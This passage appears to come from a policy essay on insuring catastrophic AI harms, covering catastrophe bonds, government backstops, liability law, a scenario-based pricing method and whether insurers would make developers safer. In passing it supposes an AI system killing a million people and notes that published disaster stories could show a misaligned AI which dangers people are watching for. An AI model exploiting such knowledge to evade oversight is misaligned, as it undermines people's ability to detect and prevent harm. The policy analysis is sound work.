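Money from a catastrophe bond would be available even if the developer went bankrupt, which is an advantage over a promise to pay later. But the bonds are expensive because every dollar of cover needs a dollar of collateral. Trout and colleagues put them at only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

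Some people hope to use the bonds' prices to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. If investors accepted 6% a year above the return on a safe asset, they would presumably put the annual chance of losing everything at 6% or less. But investors know far less than developers about the models, so they would first need someone to assess the risk for them.

Trout and colleagues want a government backstop above these private layers. In return, the government could charge a premium and require better security. It could also test whether a model helps people make weapons, using classified tests that no private company could run, and give insurers summary scores.

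### A $300 billion loss

Suppose an AI-assisted attack does $300 billion of harm, and Congress has copied the $100 billion cap from the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. This is one way the cost might be divided. The first layer matches Trout's $2 billion requirement, and the second matches the nuclear industry's shared layer. The bond is invented for this example.

| Who pays | Amount | Share of the loss |
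|---|---|---|
| The developer's compulsory insurance | $2 billion | 0.7% |
| Other developers, through a mutual | $13 billion | 4.3% |
| Bond investors | $1 billion | 0.3% |
| The government | $84 billion | 28% |
| Nobody | $200 billion | 66.7% |

The cap leaves $200 billion unpaid, so victims would receive about a third of their losses. Doubling all the private layers would save the government $16 billion, but victims would receive more only if the cap were raised.

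The government would also have trouble recovering its $84 billion. A 10% surcharge on AI policies would take more than 90 years to raise that much, even if AI insurance grew as large as American cyber insurance. As with a cyber backstop, a surcharge on all commercial insurance would be much faster but would fall mostly on businesses that had no part in the disaster. Charging the developers seems fairer. If five of them split the bill over ten years, each would pay about $1.7 billion a year.

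The mutual's members might not be able to pay for a disaster. Three Mile Island damaged the whole American nuclear industry, and Trout expects an AI disaster to hurt every developer in the same way. If members paid only after a disaster, as nuclear operators do for their shared layer, they would owe the money just as they were losing customers. Collecting the money in advance would be safer but slow. At $500 million a year, and ignoring investment returns, the mutual would need 26 years to build up $13 billion.

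An AI disaster that frightened investors would shrink insurers' assets as the claims came in, so insurers could run short of money at the same time. Allianz also faced claims while its assets shrank in September 2001, but the terrorists had not attacked the companies that drove the stock market. By one estimate that Trout and colleagues cite, the leading AI companies account for about three-quarters of the returns of the S&P 500 share index since ChatGPT's launch. This is part of why Trout and colleagues consider AI catastrophes a harder problem than terrorism.

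### Deciding what happened and who must pay

A reactor accident has a known location and operator, but an AI catastrophe can be harder to identify. If hackers shut down a power grid and an AI model wrote a third of their malware, they might have managed without it, so it would be unclear whether this was an AI catastrophe. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident".

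Trout's suggested criteria include the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, and whether the event involved critical infrastructure or weapons of mass destruction. A loss threshold is the easiest of these to check, but meeting it doesn't show that AI was responsible. Events that could have been catastrophic but weren't would be even harder to certify. The US Treasury never formally decided whether to certify the Boston Marathon bombing, even though nobody doubted that bombs had caused the damage.

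Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but victims must still show whose system harmed them. If hackers used models from three companies in an attack, exclusive liability for "the developer" doesn't determine which one pays. A layer of cover shared across the industry would let victims collect without identifying the right company.

The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI Caused Harms* reports that many scholars favour strict liability because AI systems are too opaque for victims to prove negligence or a defect. It argues that these scholars overlook how much wider liability would raise the cost of compensating people through insurance.

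Lawmakers have not been moving towards the liability that these proposals need, and developers who aren't liable for harm have little to insure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, makes large developers report their risks and safeguards, but it doesn't focus on liability and limits financial penalties to $1 million (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold (2025) told a California working group that insurance probably won't make AI companies bear the costs they impose unless the companies are liable for them.

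Terrorism cover is a poor guide to insuring catastrophic AI harm because it mainly pays owners for damage to their own property, and they don't have to establish who was at fault. Most AI proposals would instead cover a developer's liability to third parties. Victims wouldn't need their own policy, which is a great advantage given how many small firms decline terrorism cover, but they could spend years in court. The Treasury's terrorism scenarios leave out liability claims, which are most of what these proposals would insure.

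Congress could instead copy the terrorism programme more closely and require property insurers to offer their customers cover for damage caused by AI. Those customers would get their money sooner. But potential victims would pay for the cover, and the developer would have no extra reason to be careful.

### Writing a disaster before pricing it

Each of these layers needs a price, and there are no catastrophic AI losses to base one on. Daniel Carpenter, who has proposed an AI version of the Treasury's annual terrorism data call, worked out a possible method with other co-authors. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that only God knows about. Each round of their method is meant to move one from the last group into the second:

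1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. The agency could be an insurer, a nonprofit or part of the government.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely the catastrophe is and what it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for the kinds of disaster that have really happened.
4. The agency combines both sets of estimates.
5. It publishes the story and the new total.
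6. It writes another story, and the process repeats.

In one example, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in twenty New York subway cars. About 5,000 people ride in those cars before the authorities shut the subway. These details let underwriters count the people exposed and see where someone could have stopped the attack, for instance by noticing the terrorist's first request to the AI system.

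Carpenter and colleagues describe AI risk as a Lévy process, a random path that can make sudden jumps:

running total = αt + σw(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Zₙ)

Here αt is a steady trend over time t, σw(t) is the sum of many small random changes, and each Z is the cost of one catastrophe. The method ignores the first two terms and estimates only the jumps. The expected losses from different types of catastrophe add up, as in these made-up figures:

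| | Chance per year | Cost | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI incidents like those already seen | – | – | $50 million |
| Imagined failure of a power grid | 1% | $20 billion | $200 million |
| Imagined bioterrorist attack | 0.1% | $300 billion | $300 million |
| Total | | | $550 million |

An analyst who used only past losses would estimate $50 million, and one who informally included a fifth of the imagined risk would estimate $150 million. Carpenter and colleagues prove that such analysts always estimate too low, but they compare these estimates with the method's own estimate, here $550 million, rather than with the true total. If the underwriters had overestimated the probability of the bioterrorist attack tenfold, the true total would be $280 million, and both simpler estimates would be closer to it than the method's.

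The method keeps the writers and the underwriters apart because people who have spent weeks making a disaster convincing may start to believe in it. Underwriters who had no part in the writing can call the disaster nearly impossible, so that even a horrifying story adds little to the total. In the model, underwriters improve the estimate if they cut the probability fast enough as the stories become more extreme, but this doesn't show that real underwriters will be that sceptical.

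Separation doesn't solve the problem created by the stories' level of detail. The chance that a terrorist contaminates exactly twenty subway cars on a particular February morning is practically zero. An insurer needs the chance of any attack of that kind, so someone has to decide how many similar attacks each story represents, and two underwriters could reasonably differ by a factor of a hundred.

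Carpenter and colleagues also note that their own model treats catastrophes as independent, although one new AI capability could lead to several attacks in a row. They also warn that published stories might give terrorists ideas, or show a misaligned AI system which dangers people are watching for. Some stories might therefore have to stay secret, which would make them harder for insurers to share and check.

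The method still improves on the Treasury's exercise in one way, because insurers must estimate a probability. The estimates would have to cover total harm as well as insured harm, since insurers that exclude AI catastrophes could truthfully report a loss of zero. An insurer that reported an insured loss above zero might discover silent cover, and that alone could justify the first few rounds.

### Would insurers make developers more careful?

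Unlike a terrorism policyholder, who is a potential victim, an insured AI developer might cause the disaster. Cheap, unconditional cover could therefore do more harm than it does in terrorism insurance, and an insurer that sets strict conditions could do more good.

Schwarcz and Wolff don't expect insurers to be demanding enough, given how little most cyber insurers did to improve their customers' security. They think insurers will struggle to tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. CSIS says insurers also can't see which models are run by the businesses they cover, or whether the safeguards those businesses describe exist.

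Trout, who works for an AI insurer, accepts that pricing each developer's risk will be hard but thinks insurers can reduce harm under the right conditions. Insurers tend to do little to prevent harm when they have thousands of small customers, because inspections cost too much and they can learn the risk from claims. An insurer that would owe victims $2 billion if any one of five developers caused a catastrophe could afford to send engineers to all five, and would lose too much by waiting for a claim. If it were the only insurer in the market, it would have no competitors to copy its safety research. Strict liability would also help, because victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness in court, so an insurer would save less money by hiding evidence of it.

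Trout thinks even crude pricing could do some good. A premium that rose with the scale of a developer's operations would give the developer a reason to expand more slowly, though not to make each system safer. An insurer could also refuse to cover a developer that lacked particular safeguards.

Studies of pollution insurance give this argument some support. Cover for small, frequent pollution seems to have made firms less careful or changed little, while cover for rare disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm. The evidence from nuclear insurance is more mixed. American Nuclear Insurers inspects plants and charges more for the riskier ones, and its ratings correlate with the federal regulator's reports. But it was already insuring reactors at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. Trout takes this as a reason to prefer mutuals, since nuclear operators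 set up their own mutual and inspectorate after the accident and safety improved. Regulators also became stricter over the same period, so it is hard to say how much the mutual contributed.

Trout also concedes that insurers handle deliberate misuse and dangers nobody has thought of poorly, which weakens the case for using insurance against some of the catastrophes it is supposed to cover. An insurer can check whether a developer screens its users, but it can't inspect the users themselves. It would probably have the most influence over accidents inside a developer's own systems, unless the members who own the mutual all preferred lower standards.

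### Harms that leave nobody to claim

Insurance can't pay for the worst outcomes feared from AI, and it does little to discourage them. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a hypothetical AI system that kills a million people. At $5 million per death, the damages would be $5 trillion, about seven times the capital of the world's reinsurers. The developer would go bankrupt long before damages reached that total, so it would have no financial reason to care whether one million or ten million people died.

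Human extinction would leave nobody to make a claim, so an insurer could profitably sell cover against it for a dollar a year. That premium would not reflect the risk or give the developer a reason to reduce it. Trout deliberately limited a 2024 proposal to losses that are catastrophic but still insurable.

Noema suggests using punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, to hold developers liable for the risk of uninsurable losses. Suppose an AI system causes a $10 million accident that had a one in a thousand chance of becoming a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss from that disaster was $1 billion, so a court could order the developer to pay that amount even though the disaster didn't happen. Developers would then have a reason to prevent harms that nobody could sue over, as long as smaller accidents gave warning of them.

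Punitive damages conflict with the plans to make AI catastrophes insurable, because insurers would find developers' liability easier to cover if the law limited such damages or ruled them out. The court would also have to know that the chance of catastrophe was, say, one in a thousand, and it would have no more data than the insurers do.
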